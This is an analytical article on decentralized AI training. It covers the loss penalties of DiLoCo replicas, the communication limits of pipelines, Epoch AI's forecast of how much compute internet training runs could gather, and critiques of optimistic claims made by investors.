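With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in conventional training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. At 10 billion parameters, two replicas gave a slightly lower loss than conventional training, and four gave a loss 0.29% higher. The gap for four replicas had been 0.18% at 4 billion parameters, so the steady improvement with size did not continue to the largest model. That may be because Charles and colleagues did not tune the two largest models separately.

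Part of DiLoCo's good performance comes from its outer update, which helps by itself. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no traffic, also beat conventional training at every size. A developer could use the outer update in one data centre too. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight replicas raised the loss by 1.5% compared with single-replica DiLoCo and by 1.1% compared with conventional training.

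Epoch AI reads the study as showing that going from one node to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. The study does not give this number, but its data allow a check. For conventional training, loss falls in proportion to *N*^−0.0953, where *N* is the number of parameters. Compute grows with *N*², because larger models also get more text. The extra compute needed to make up for a higher loss is therefore

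*penalty* = (*loss with eight replicas* / *loss with conventional training*)^21

where the exponent is 2 / 0.0953. A loss 1% higher costs about 23% more compute. By this formula, the penalty is 2.2 for the model with 35 million parameters, 1.5 for the one with 335 million and 1.25 for the one with 2.4 billion. A single curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo results gives 1.6. Epoch AI's 1.5 is thus a fair middle value, but probably too high for the large models that people want to train.

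### From eight replicas to 10,000

Epoch AI then says that, "naively", training on 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as centralized training. It seems to assume that each eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the penalty by 1.5. Going from one node to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5 to the power of 4.4 is about 6. Extending the fitted curve in the same way gives a penalty of almost 9.

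The arithmetic is correct, but 10,000 is 1,250 times the most replicas used in the study. Charles and colleagues also fitted a rule for the best batch size. For a 10-billion-parameter model on 10,000 replicas, the rule gives each replica less than one 2,048-token sequence per step. Such a run would need much larger batches than they recommend, and the study provides no evidence on how well those would work.

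A more recent experiment covers part of the gap. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-million-parameter model on up to 96 replicas with a fixed total of about 10 billion tokens. They compared AdamW, the optimiser Charles and colleagues used, with several others. The table shows how much higher the loss was than in conventional training with the same optimiser. The second column extends Charles and colleagues' fitted curve.

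| Replicas | Fitted curve | AdamW, measured | SOAP, measured | SPlus, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0% |
| **16** | 3.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| **32** | 4.1% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| **64** | 4.9% | 8.9% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| **96** | 5.4% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 2.1% |

With eight replicas, AdamW's penalty of 1.7% matches what Charles and colleagues measured for a model of similar size. With 96, the penalty is 11.8%, more than twice what their curve predicts. By the formula above, that corresponds to roughly ten times the compute, already more than the six times Epoch AI expected for 10,000 nodes. The conversion is rough because the two studies used different data, and Belilovsky and colleagues kept the total batch fixed where a larger one might have helped. Still, the penalty rises faster than the simple extrapolation assumes.

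The other optimisers did much better. SPlus's 2.1% makes it look slightly better than it was, though, because SPlus did worse than SOAP in conventional training. With 96 replicas, SPlus reached a loss of 2.663, which is 3.9% above SOAP's conventional result of 2.563, the best in the experiment. That gap corresponds to about 2.2 times the compute.

The optimiser matters because each replica applies it before the updates are averaged. When 96 replicas split a batch, each gets a noisy gradient because it sees only a small part of the text. AdamW rescales each number in the gradient according to its recent size, and rescaling 96 noisy gradients before averaging them gives a different update from averaging first. Much of the noise left in AdamW's updates after averaging is concentrated in a few directions, including some where small errors are very harmful. SOAP and SPlus spread this noise more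 evenly.

Belilovsky and colleagues tested this by having 64 replicas of a smaller model merge after every step, so that they had no time to drift apart. With AdamW, the loss was 9.6% higher than in conventional training, compared with 11% higher when the replicas merged every 30 steps. Most of the extra loss therefore came from splitting the work among separate optimisers. A faster link would not remove it unless the replicas used the link to average their gradients before each optimiser update, as in conventional training.

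SOAP and SPlus need more memory than AdamW, and extra memory is easier to find in a data centre than on a gaming card. Horoi and colleagues' method, IsoLoCo, needs almost no extra memory on each replica because it keeps AdamW and changes only how the updates are merged. With 64 replicas and suitable settings, IsoLoCo lowered the loss from about 2.88 to 2.70, though SPlus reached 2.65.

A larger model should also reduce the penalty. With 64 replicas, SPlus's penalty fell from 3.1% for a model with 178 million parameters to 1.4% for the one with 512 million. A run with thousands of replicas would presumably train a much larger model than either. The model's size could bring the penalty well below what these small models suggest, or the number of replicas could raise it well above that, and a test with 96 replicas cannot show which effect would be larger.

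### Which arrangements the tests resemble

The experiments with two to 16 replicas are good evidence about training across a few campuses. A company that treats each campus as one replica stays within the range where the penalty is small or absent, however many chips each campus has. Google's tests come closest to this case, because each replica was a group of chips with fast connections.

Pooled clusters are near the upper end of that range. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 replicas at a time and Covenant-72B up to 20. Such runs can also grow without adding replicas. If each of Covenant-72B's 20 peers had contributed 1,000 GPUs instead of eight, the run would have had 125 times as much hardware and the same number of updates to merge. Even without the work of managing more participants, the penalty for adding replicas gives organisers a reason to seek larger partners before seeking additional ones.

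Thousands of home computers, each with a full replica, are far outside the tested range. Most of the experiments used machines that were similar to one another, stayed online and did honest work, so they provide little evidence about the other difficulties of a volunteer network. Charles and colleagues calculated their training times from assumed link speeds instead of measuring them over a real network.

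### Splitting the model to reduce the number of replicas

Supporters of volunteer training can fairly object to the 10,000-replica calculation because 10,000 machines need not mean 10,000 replicas. If each replica is a pipeline of 80 machines, there are only 125 replicas, and by Epoch AI's rule the penalty would fall from 6 to about 2.6. Pluralis-8B already worked this way, running on about 100 machines with no stage having many more than 16 copies. Its workers averaged small parts of the model at a time instead of using DiLoCo, so the penalties measured for DiLoCo apply to it only loosely.

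Splitting a model into stages does not by itself change the result of training, so the remaining problem is the constant traffic between stages. Avraham and colleagues' argument that this gets easier as models grow is known as the "square-cube law", which Epoch AI takes from a 2023 paper on SWARM, an earlier pipeline method for unreliable machines. Let *d* be the width of the model, the number of values that pass from one layer to the next for each token. A transformer block has about 12*d*² parameters and needs six FLOP per parameter, so

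*arithmetic per token in a stage of b blocks* ≈ 72*bd*²

*values sent per token* ≈ 2*d*

The factor of two in the second line accounts for the activations a stage sends forward and the gradients it sends back. Dividing the first line by the second gives 36*bd* operations for every value sent. If *d* doubles, the machine does twice as much arithmetic per value sent, so a link half as fast is enough.

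For example, a GPU that does 30 trillion useful FLOP per second and holds four blocks with a width of 4,096 processes about 6,200 tokens per second. At 16 bits per value, it has to send about 810 megabits per second. If the width doubles, the GPU processes a quarter as many tokens per second but sends twice as much data for each, so it needs only about 410 megabits per second.

However, the four blocks now have 3.2 billion parameters instead of 800 million, and a gaming card may not have enough memory to train them. If the card can fit only one of the wider blocks, it again processes 6,200 tokens per second but sends twice as much data per token, about 1.6 gigabits per second. The law holds when the machines grow with the model, but each machine needs a faster link when the model is spread over more machines of the same size.

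Pluralis's hundredfold compression can make up for this. According to Epoch AI, it works by restricting the activations to a small subspace. If they vary in only, say, 41 directions, a stage can send 41 coordinates, from which the next stage can reconstruct all 4,096 values. Even the 1.6 gigabits would shrink to 16 megabits, well within the capacity of a home connection. But the restriction also limits what the model can represent, and a pipeline cannot fix errors the way SparseLoCo does, because the next stage needs the activations immediately and the sender cannot hold part of them back for a later round.

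Pipelines also do not reduce the amount of text that must be in progress at once. Keeping 10,000 machines busy takes at least 10,000 sequences, whether each machine holds the whole model or one eightieth of it. DeepSeek v3's largest batch had about 15,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a batch of that size is possible for a very large model. A model the size of Pluralis-8B, which used 2,048 sequences per update, would leave most of the 10,000 machines without useful work.

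## Estimates of how much computing power could be gathered

Low-communication methods still need someone to supply the machines. In a December 2025 forecast, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many machines there could be. It concluded that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but that organisers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. The forecast covers volunteer networks and pooled clusters but not multi-campus runs, which Epoch AI treats separately.

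The argument for feasibility starts from INTELLECT-1, which used 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that with stronger compression, the same connections could have carried the updates of a model eight times as large. Developers normally train a larger model on proportionally more text, so the run could have used 8 × 8 = 64 times as much compute. Exchanging updates while the machines compute would allow the model to double in size, which would multiply compute by another factor of four. Together the two changes would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of what Llama 3.1 used. Epoch AI expects other techniques to make up the difference, though many of them are untested at scale.

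Covenant-72B has since provided a partial test. It was seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, and the compression worked, but the run used only eight times as much compute because the amount of text hardly changed. The maximum number of servers training at once rose from 14 to 20, and most of the extra compute came from faster chips and a longer run. Better communication made a larger model possible, but not many more machines joined, which supports Epoch AI's view that hardware is now the tighter limit.

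### How Epoch AI gets five and a half years

Epoch AI says that the compute of decentralized projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. The gap between them therefore shrinks by a factor of four each year, and the time until it closes is

*years* = ln(*gap*) / ln(*growth of decentralized runs* / *growth of frontier runs*)

Epoch AI puts the compute gap between frontier and decentralized training runs at a factor of 1,000. That gap would close in five years, but Epoch AI's published estimate is five and a half. The difference is probably due to rounding, since xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience 40B, and a gap of that size would take 5.4 years to close. Either way, decentralized runs would catch up around 2031 if both trends held.

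The time needed to close the gap depends much more on the growth rates than on the gap's current size. If decentralized runs grew tenfold a year instead of 20-fold, a gap of 1,000 would take ten years to close, and if they grew fivefold, it would never close.

The 20-fold rate comes from a total increase of 600,000-fold. Epoch AI's largest internet runs took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the series must have begun at around 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single H100 at 40% utilisation does that much arithmetic in 4 to 42 minutes, so the first projects were tiny tests of whether the methods worked. Much of the growth reflects the move from tests to real training runs, and that move can only happen once.

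### One growth series, two arrangements

The type of arrangement in the series also changes over time. DeDLOC, one of the early systems, joined up volunteers' machines in 2021. The recent runs that Epoch AI names are INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis. The first two belong with the pooled clusters. Epoch AI lists the third separately from the smaller model that Pluralis trained through a volunteer network, so it isn't volunteer training either. A trend line from the early tests to these runs therefore partly measures the replacement of home computers by data-centre servers.

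When the arrangements are separated, the rates look quite different, but there are very few runs to compare. To treat all the individual runs alike, the table uses six FLOP per parameter per token for each. For Pluralis-8B, this gives a somewhat lower total than the published 3.08 × 10²² FLOP.

| | Earlier compute | Later compute | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI's combined series** | About 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2020 | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 2025 | 600,000-fold, or about 20-fold a year |
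| **Volunteer networks** | Node0-7.5B, 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 2025 | Pluralis-8B, 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, June 2026 | 16-fold |
| **Pooled clusters** | INTELLECT-1, 6 × 10²² FLOP, late 2024 | Covenant-72B, 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, March 2026 | 8-fold in about 16 months, or nearly 5-fold a year |

The 16-fold increase is weak evidence of how fast the supply of volunteers is growing, because it compares only two runs, both organised by Pluralis. The company also decided how many contributors to admit and itself did most of the work in the larger run.

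The figure for pooled clusters matters more because these runs are closest to the frontier. They grew at about the same rate as frontier runs, which would leave the gap unchanged. The rate depends only on the first and last runs, so counting Consilience 40B, which came between them, doesn't change it.

### Folding@home and the supply of volunteers

Epoch AI looks at three other cases to judge how far the growth could continue. The first is Folding@home, which at its peak reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a training run at that speed would use

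(2.43 × 10¹⁸) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is a little over half the training compute of Llama 3.1 and about 800 times that of Pluralis-8B. Folding@home ran on computers that people lent without payment, so it is evidence about volunteer networks.

The estimate is generous in assuming that the network would stay at its peak for 100 days and lose no speed to communication. Folding@home reached that peak in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when millions of people were at home and wanted to help with research on the virus. They are unlikely to be as eager to help train a start-up's language model. But the peak dates from 2020, and the same number of people with today's gaming cards could supply considerably more computing power.

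The larger problem is that a home computer can work on its piece of a protein simulation for hours without exchanging data with other volunteers' machines. Folding@home therefore shows how many people will lend their machines to a cause, but not how many machines could train one model together.

Reinforcement learning resembles Folding@home more closely, because machines can generate a model's attempts at a task without exchanging gradients. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters, and generating them took four times as much compute as the training did. Volunteers might therefore contribute more FLOP to this later stage than to pretraining. However, INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model that somebody else had pretrained.

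### Bitcoin and the supply of paid operators

The second case is Bitcoin, a network of machines that repeatedly guess at a numerical puzzle and earn new coins for their owners. Epoch AI values the equipment at about $30 billion, using a cost estimate that the mining company IREN gave its investors in 2024. Capacity for 10¹⁸ guesses per second costs about $30 million, with $18.9 million for the machines and about $11 million for 15 megawatts of buildings and power equipment. The whole network made about 943 times as many guesses per second, which brings the total cost to $28 billion.

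Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI hardware would buy roughly a one-gigawatt data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Figures for Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre support this. Epoch AI now puts that site at the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and a capital cost of $35 billion. At that rate, $30 billion would buy about 600,000 H100s. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or half as many at 16 bits.

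Epoch AI compared sums of money. Mining chips can do only one kind of calculation, so the existing Bitcoin machines could not be used to train a model. Comparing electricity instead would have given a much higher result. At IREN's 15 megawatts per unit of capacity, the Bitcoin network would need about 14 gigawatts, or 13 times as much power as New Carlisle. AI chips that use that much power would cost over $400 billion, so money is the more sensible measure.

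Bitcoin shows that independent owners will invest tens of billions of dollars if a network pays them enough. These owners are largely industrial companies like IREN, which rents or builds large sites and reports to shareholders. They are much more like the possible owners of pooled clusters than like people with a gaming PC, so Epoch AI's estimate of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP does not apply to volunteers.

Bitcoin's payments may also not carry over well to training. A mining machine is nearly worthless for anything else, so its owner keeps it running as long as the coins are worth more than the electricity. A GPU owner can rent the card to somebody else, so a training network has to match that rent with money from selling the model, from investors or from the buyers of a token. Covenant AI paid its peers in tokens, and the dispute that followed showed how fragile such an arrangement can be. Bitcoin miners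 also don't need fast connections to one another, so their network avoids the communication overhead of a training run.

### The world's stock of AI chips

The third case is all AI hardware. In December 2025 Epoch AI counted the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s and suggested that a "significant fraction" could be idle for long periods. It gave no measurement of how much was idle, and added that decentralized projects could get only a small part of the total.

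According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other cloud companies, AI developers, governments and smaller owners held the rest, equivalent to about 4.6 million H100s. This count converts chips to H100s by their rated 8-bit speed, so it is only a rough guide to how fast they would train a model.

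A developer can use chips it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A coalition could rent chips from the same companies if they had any left. Some chips outside the five companies are also unavailable because their owners need them, as xAI does for Grok.

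Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Much of the rest was used for other work, such as running models for customers. The same page summarises a May 2026 analysis that found demand for this work growing much faster than supply. If so, chip owners have less reason to leave chips idle or rent them cheaply to a training network than they did when Epoch AI made its forecast.

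Still, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need very little of this total. It would occupy about 39,000 H100s for 100 days at 30% utilisation, which is a quarter of 1% of the world's stock and less than 1% of what the five companies don't own. The world's supply of chips therefore doesn't limit pooled clusters, but the organiser has to find owners willing to commit them and the money to pay for them.

A single donor can supply more computing power than any of the networks has gathered so far. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of compute from the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026)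 puts the plan at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over about three months on 792 GPUs (11 racks of 72), which would be nearly six times the training compute of Covenant-72B. Marin isn't an internet run, but it shares the decentralized projects' aim of giving outsiders a large open model, and one donation was more effective for that purpose than recruiting dozens of peers.

### How much the networks could grow

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that today's largest decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. Longer runs would raise the increase in training compute to between 50- and 5,000-fold. The growth range is wide because its lower end comes from unpaid volunteers and its upper end from industrial companies that expect a profit. It does not show that a volunteer network could grow 3,000-fold or that paid operators would stop at 30-fold.

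Both ends also seem to start from roughly the speed of Covenant-72B, a pooled run. Pluralis-8B, a volunteer run, averaged about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a volunteer network could grow around 320-fold before it reached Folding@home's peak. For pooled clusters, the growth from Covenant-72B's speed to that of a gigawatt data centre would be nearly 4,000-fold. Volunteers have much more room to grow than 30-fold only because they start so low, and they would still end up with less than a hundredth of the compute that Bitcoin-scale investment could buy.

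There is a further problem with the timing. Epoch AI says that growth of 50- to 5,000-fold could keep the present trend going for three to six years. At 20-fold a year, the networks would reach those limits much sooner:

ln(50) / ln(20) ≈ 1.3 years

ln(5,000) / ln(20) ≈ 2.8 years

The calculation gives three to six years with fourfold growth, the rate at which the gap to the frontier shrinks. Epoch AI probably used that rate by mistake. It would be correct only if the limits rose fivefold a year along with frontier runs, and there is no reason to expect either the number of willing volunteers or the money in a network like Bitcoin to grow that fast.

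The correction strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion. If pooled clusters grew 20-fold a year from December 2025, they would reach the upper limit of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the autumn of 2028, before catching up with frontier runs. By then, frontier runs growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 would use about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 15 times as much.

### What happened in 2026

Growth in the first year since the forecast has fallen short of the trend. Twenty-fold growth from Consilience 40B would have produced an internet run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026. The largest known internet run is still Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI published the forecast. It used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, only 1.7 times as much as Consilience 40B and a twelfth of what the trend would give. The compute used in the largest pooled-cluster run has grown eightfold in the two years since INTELLECT-1, or a little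 under threefold a year.

One year is a short test, because the record rises in jumps and a single well-funded project could bring it back to the trend. But the large projects of 2026 do not suggest this was about to happen. Covenant AI fell out with the network that paid its peers, Macrocosmos stopped Orion-100B after two days to save money, and Pluralis's second run of the year was smaller than its first.

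How well the prediction held up also depends on which runs count as decentralized. The Di-PS run, which joined one provider's own clusters over slow links, may have used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including it would show tenfold growth in 2026, which is half the predicted rate but six times the rate the internet projects achieved. The extra growth would come from a company using chips it already controlled, so it would not be evidence that independent owners were pooling more hardware.

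The frontier has been harder to follow because developers seldom publish their compute. Epoch AI still estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six, and still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, though larger ones may have gone unreported. Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest internet run to date. When the forecast was made, the ratio was about 1,700. Developers' data centres have also grown, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

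### How much compute a frontier model takes

Information Anthropic released in December 2026 makes the gap look smaller. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

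The limit seems to cover reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of model sizes, replied that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He also cut several of his estimates. He had expected a frontier model of 2027 to start with a pretraining run of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, and now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit arithmetic. These figures are an informed outsider's guesses.

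The table compares the two figures for the frontier with the largest run of each internet arrangement.

| | Compute | Compared with Covenant-72B | Compared with Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4, as Epoch AI estimates it** | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 times as much | 19,000 times as much |
| **Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026** | 10²⁶ FLOP | 210 times as much | 3,900 times as much |

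The gap between Covenant-72B and most of the recent Claude models is therefore at most a factor of about 210. It is smaller for the models that used "considerably less", in Anthropic's words, quoted by backslashN. For a volunteer network, the gap is still a factor of thousands. Contributors did only about a third of the work in Pluralis-8B, so 10²⁶ FLOP is more than 10,000 times what they supplied.

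Kaplan's statement shows that the most capable model need not come from the largest training run, so "the frontier" in the forecast could mean either. A decentralized project might match the compute used to train a leading model while remaining far behind the largest runs. The statement does not show that Epoch AI was wrong about Grok 4, which Kaplan's company did not train.

Matching the compute would not be enough to match the model, though. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and Anthropic doesn't publish all of its methods. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's data, that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can raise scores like this without any change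 in the pretraining result. If Anthropic needs less compute because it has better methods, an outsider with 10²⁶ FLOP and older methods would get a weaker model.

Anthropic still has a lot of hardware, despite the lower figure. At 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the 700,000 H100 equivalents at New Carlisle could do 10²⁶ FLOP in five and a half days. A coalition that needed 100 days for a run that size could not repeat it if something went wrong, while the owner of a site like New Carlisle could train many models and choose the best.

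A fixed target of 10²⁶ FLOP, however, is much easier to reach than a moving frontier. If the compute used in pooled runs grew fivefold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, a run would reach that target in mid-2029. At the slower rate of the past two years, counted from December 2026, it would take until about 2032. A pooled run in 2029 could therefore use as much compute as a leading model did in 2026, even if Epoch AI is right to doubt that such runs will catch up with the frontier this decade.

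### What 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would require

Two hypothetical runs show how differently pooled clusters and volunteers would have to reach the target of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching it in 100 days takes 1.16 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP/s. The number of GPUs needed is that speed divided by the useful speed of each GPU.

The cluster estimate assumes B200s, rated at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit operations. The volunteer estimate assumes an even mix of RTX 4090s, rated at about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and RTX 5090s, rated at about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Neither estimate accounts for the extra compute needed because the work is split among replicas.

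| | Pooled clusters | Volunteer network |
|---|---|---|
| **GPU** | B200 | RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 |
| **Rated speed of each** | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on average |
| **Utilisation** | 30% | 20% |
| **Useful speed of each** | 6.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| **GPUs needed at all times** | About 17,000 | About 300,000 |

Nine clusters of 2,000 B200s would be enough for the first run. Each cluster would have more than 12 times as many GPUs as Covenant-72B's 20 peers had in total (160). The nearest precedent is Di-PS, which used up to nine clusters, but its chips were equivalent to only about 3,300 H100s and it ran for 33 days. The hypothetical run would need nearly 12 times as much hardware for three times as long.

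Assuming 30% of the rated speed is also somewhat optimistic. Covenant-72B achieved about 22%, and Marin's planned compute implies less than 20% even at a single site. At 22%, the run would need over 23,000 B200s, or 12 clusters.

Cruz gives a price of $50 an hour for a server with eight B200s. At that rate, renting 17,000 B200s for 100 days would cost about $255 million. Nine partners would each pay about $28 million. Governments, large companies and a few start-ups can afford that, but it is about 100 times what it cost to keep Covenant-72B's peers running. The partners would also have to agree on who gets the model.

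The volunteer run has no close precedent. Pluralis-8B rarely had many more than 60 contributor nodes at once, so 300,000 GPUs would be a 5,000-fold increase. The required speed is almost five times Folding@home's peak, and the network would have to sustain it for more than three months. The 20% utilisation is about what the middle stages of Pluralis-8B achieved.

Keeping the machines available would be a bigger obstacle than paying for electricity. A gaming card that draws half a kilowatt uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours in 100 days, which costs $180 at an illustrative price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many enthusiasts could pay that, but they would also have to leave their PCs running day and night and stop using the cards for anything else. If each machine were available for only eight hours a day, the network would need at least 900,000 of them. It would need several times as many with software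 like Agora's, which takes nearly seven hours to bring a returning worker up to date.

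## Claims that apply evidence from one arrangement to another

Pooled clusters and volunteers would need very different machines to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but public arguments about decentralized training seldom distinguish between them. Advocates cite runs on data-centre servers as proof that laptops can compete with the largest companies. Someone could just as easily conclude from the speed of a home connection that no group of outsiders could train a large model. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that people often used "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably. They also estimated that start-ups in the field had raised around $145 million, so many of the people who know most about these runs have a financial interest in them.

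### Data-centre servers as evidence for laptops and phones

In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026), Jake Brukhman makes one of the broadest optimistic claims, that people who earn a return on their contributions could form a network of "millions of laptops, phones and servers" with more computing power than any data centre. His main evidence is two training runs, Pluralis-8B and a 72-billion-parameter model that is evidently Covenant-72B, which he says both took place "entirely outside a corporate data center".

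Brukhman founded and runs CoinFund, an investment firm. Fair Observer discloses that the firm holds stakes in decentralized AI companies but doesn't name them. One is Pluralis, which CoinFund first funded in 2024, according to *Our Investment in Pluralis* by Brukhman, Braathen and Sharma.

Covenant-72B is evidence about pooled clusters. It used about twenty peers at a time, each with at least eight B200s, which together can draw eight kilowatts, excluding the rest of the server. It ran outside a corporate data centre only in the sense that no single company's building housed all of it. Pluralis-8B is closer to what Brukhman describes. He says it used thousands of GPUs, but it had 330 contributor nodes over the whole run, rarely many more than 60 at once, and at least half were probably hosted servers.

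Brukhman's argument about cost contains the same confusion. He writes that a distributed network uses devices that people have already paid for and that "incur no cooling costs". This is roughly true of a gaming PC that would otherwise stand idle, but someone who rents a GPU for a run pays for the building and the cooling through the hourly price. Brukhman also writes that decentralized training has proved cheaper per run than conventional training, but he doesn't say which run showed this. The nearest evidence suggests the opposite. Cruz estimates that the GPUs in Orion-100B would have trained about one and a half times as fast in one place.

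Brukhman then cites Epoch AI to claim that decentralized training is closing the gap at about four times the rate at which data centres are growing. Epoch AI did find growth of 20-fold a year against fivefold, but he leaves out that the gap was about 1,000-fold and that Epoch AI did not expect decentralized projects to catch up this decade. The growth rates also circulate without their source. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor, calls the resulting forecast "the Pluralis number" and objects that early growth is fast because it starts from so little.

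Brukhman's historical comparison is the personal computer, which overturned IBM's belief that serious computing needed a mainframe. But PCs succeeded because each user could work separately, without joining thousands of machines into one calculation and merging the results every few minutes. The comparison better fits another of his examples, the Apple laptops that can fine-tune a model on their own, but those laptops don't need a network.

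His strongest argument is about specialised models. Researchers in biology or materials science may want a specialised model that needs far less compute than a frontier model, and existing networks can train models of a useful size. This is a good reason to build such networks, but it does not support the claim that they will overtake the largest developers.

On the podcast All-In, Palihapitiya told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a training run on Bittensor by "random people" who contributed "excess compute". He apparently meant Covenant-72B, although he gave its size as 4 billion parameters. Huang called it "our modern version of folding at home". Folding@home's volunteers lent ordinary computers without payment, whereas a Covenant peer needed a server that costs about $50 an hour and earned tokens for it. Gill (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Calls Bittensor Modern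 'Folding@Home'* that Bittensor's token passed $300 for the first time since November after the conversation.

People without a stake in the start-ups have made similar leaps. In *Import AI 380*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, cautiously took a 1.3-billion-parameter research model as a clue that future groups might pool hardware as BitTorrent users share files. A few months later, he wrote more boldly in *Import AI 393* (Clark, 2024) that Prime Intellect was changing the idea that "centralized blobs of compute" will define the frontier. He based this on INTELLECT-1, which is weak evidence about the frontier because it used about one-six-hundredth of the compute of Llama 3.1.

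### Folding@home and cryptocurrency as evidence of supply

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, made the case for training on consumer hardware in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), before his company had trained a model in public. He defines decentralized training as training on "swarms of consumer-grade compute" and answers four objections, each stated in its strongest form.

His technical answers mostly rest on the right kind of evidence. He cites SWARM, which trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200-megabit-per-second links at about half the normal speed. He also notes that one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up only about 2 gigabytes. Training a layer with an ordinary optimiser needs more, perhaps 14 gigabytes, but that still fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. A full replica would need about 80 of these cards, one for each layer. Pluralis-8B has since shown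 that this general kind of pipeline can work, though with seven stages rather than 80.

Long uses different evidence when he asks whether a swarm could ever be big enough. He concedes that Folding@home peaked at about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in 2024 alone. (His figure for the peak, 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is half of Epoch AI's, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.) He therefore looks to Bitcoin, whose miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, compared with 240 megawatts for Meta's new chips. From this he concludes that decentralized training could assemble computing power "several orders of magnitude larger than the centralized case".

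The Bitcoin figure is about 70 times Meta's, which is not "several orders of magnitude." More importantly, Long's definition concerns consumer hardware, but Bitcoin's miners are largely industrial companies, so his evidence of scale is more relevant to pooled clusters.

The comparison is also out of date. Anthropic's New Carlisle site has 1.1 gigawatts, which reduces Bitcoin's lead over the largest AI sites from about 70-fold to 16-fold. The world's AI chips together probably use more power than Bitcoin did. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that there are about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide. At New Carlisle's power use per H100 equivalent, they would draw about 31 gigawatts.

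Gensyn's *GPT@home* makes a similar argument. Gensyn, a start-up building a network of this kind, imagines a "global cluster" of laptops, gaming desktops and eventually phones. It acknowledges that the decentralized methods of the time mostly stopped at 1 to 2 billion parameters, and that the GPUs used for Llama 3.1 had about seven times Folding@home's peak speed. It says volunteer projects have stayed limited in scale because contributors pay all the costs themselves, and it looks to cryptocurrency for a solution.

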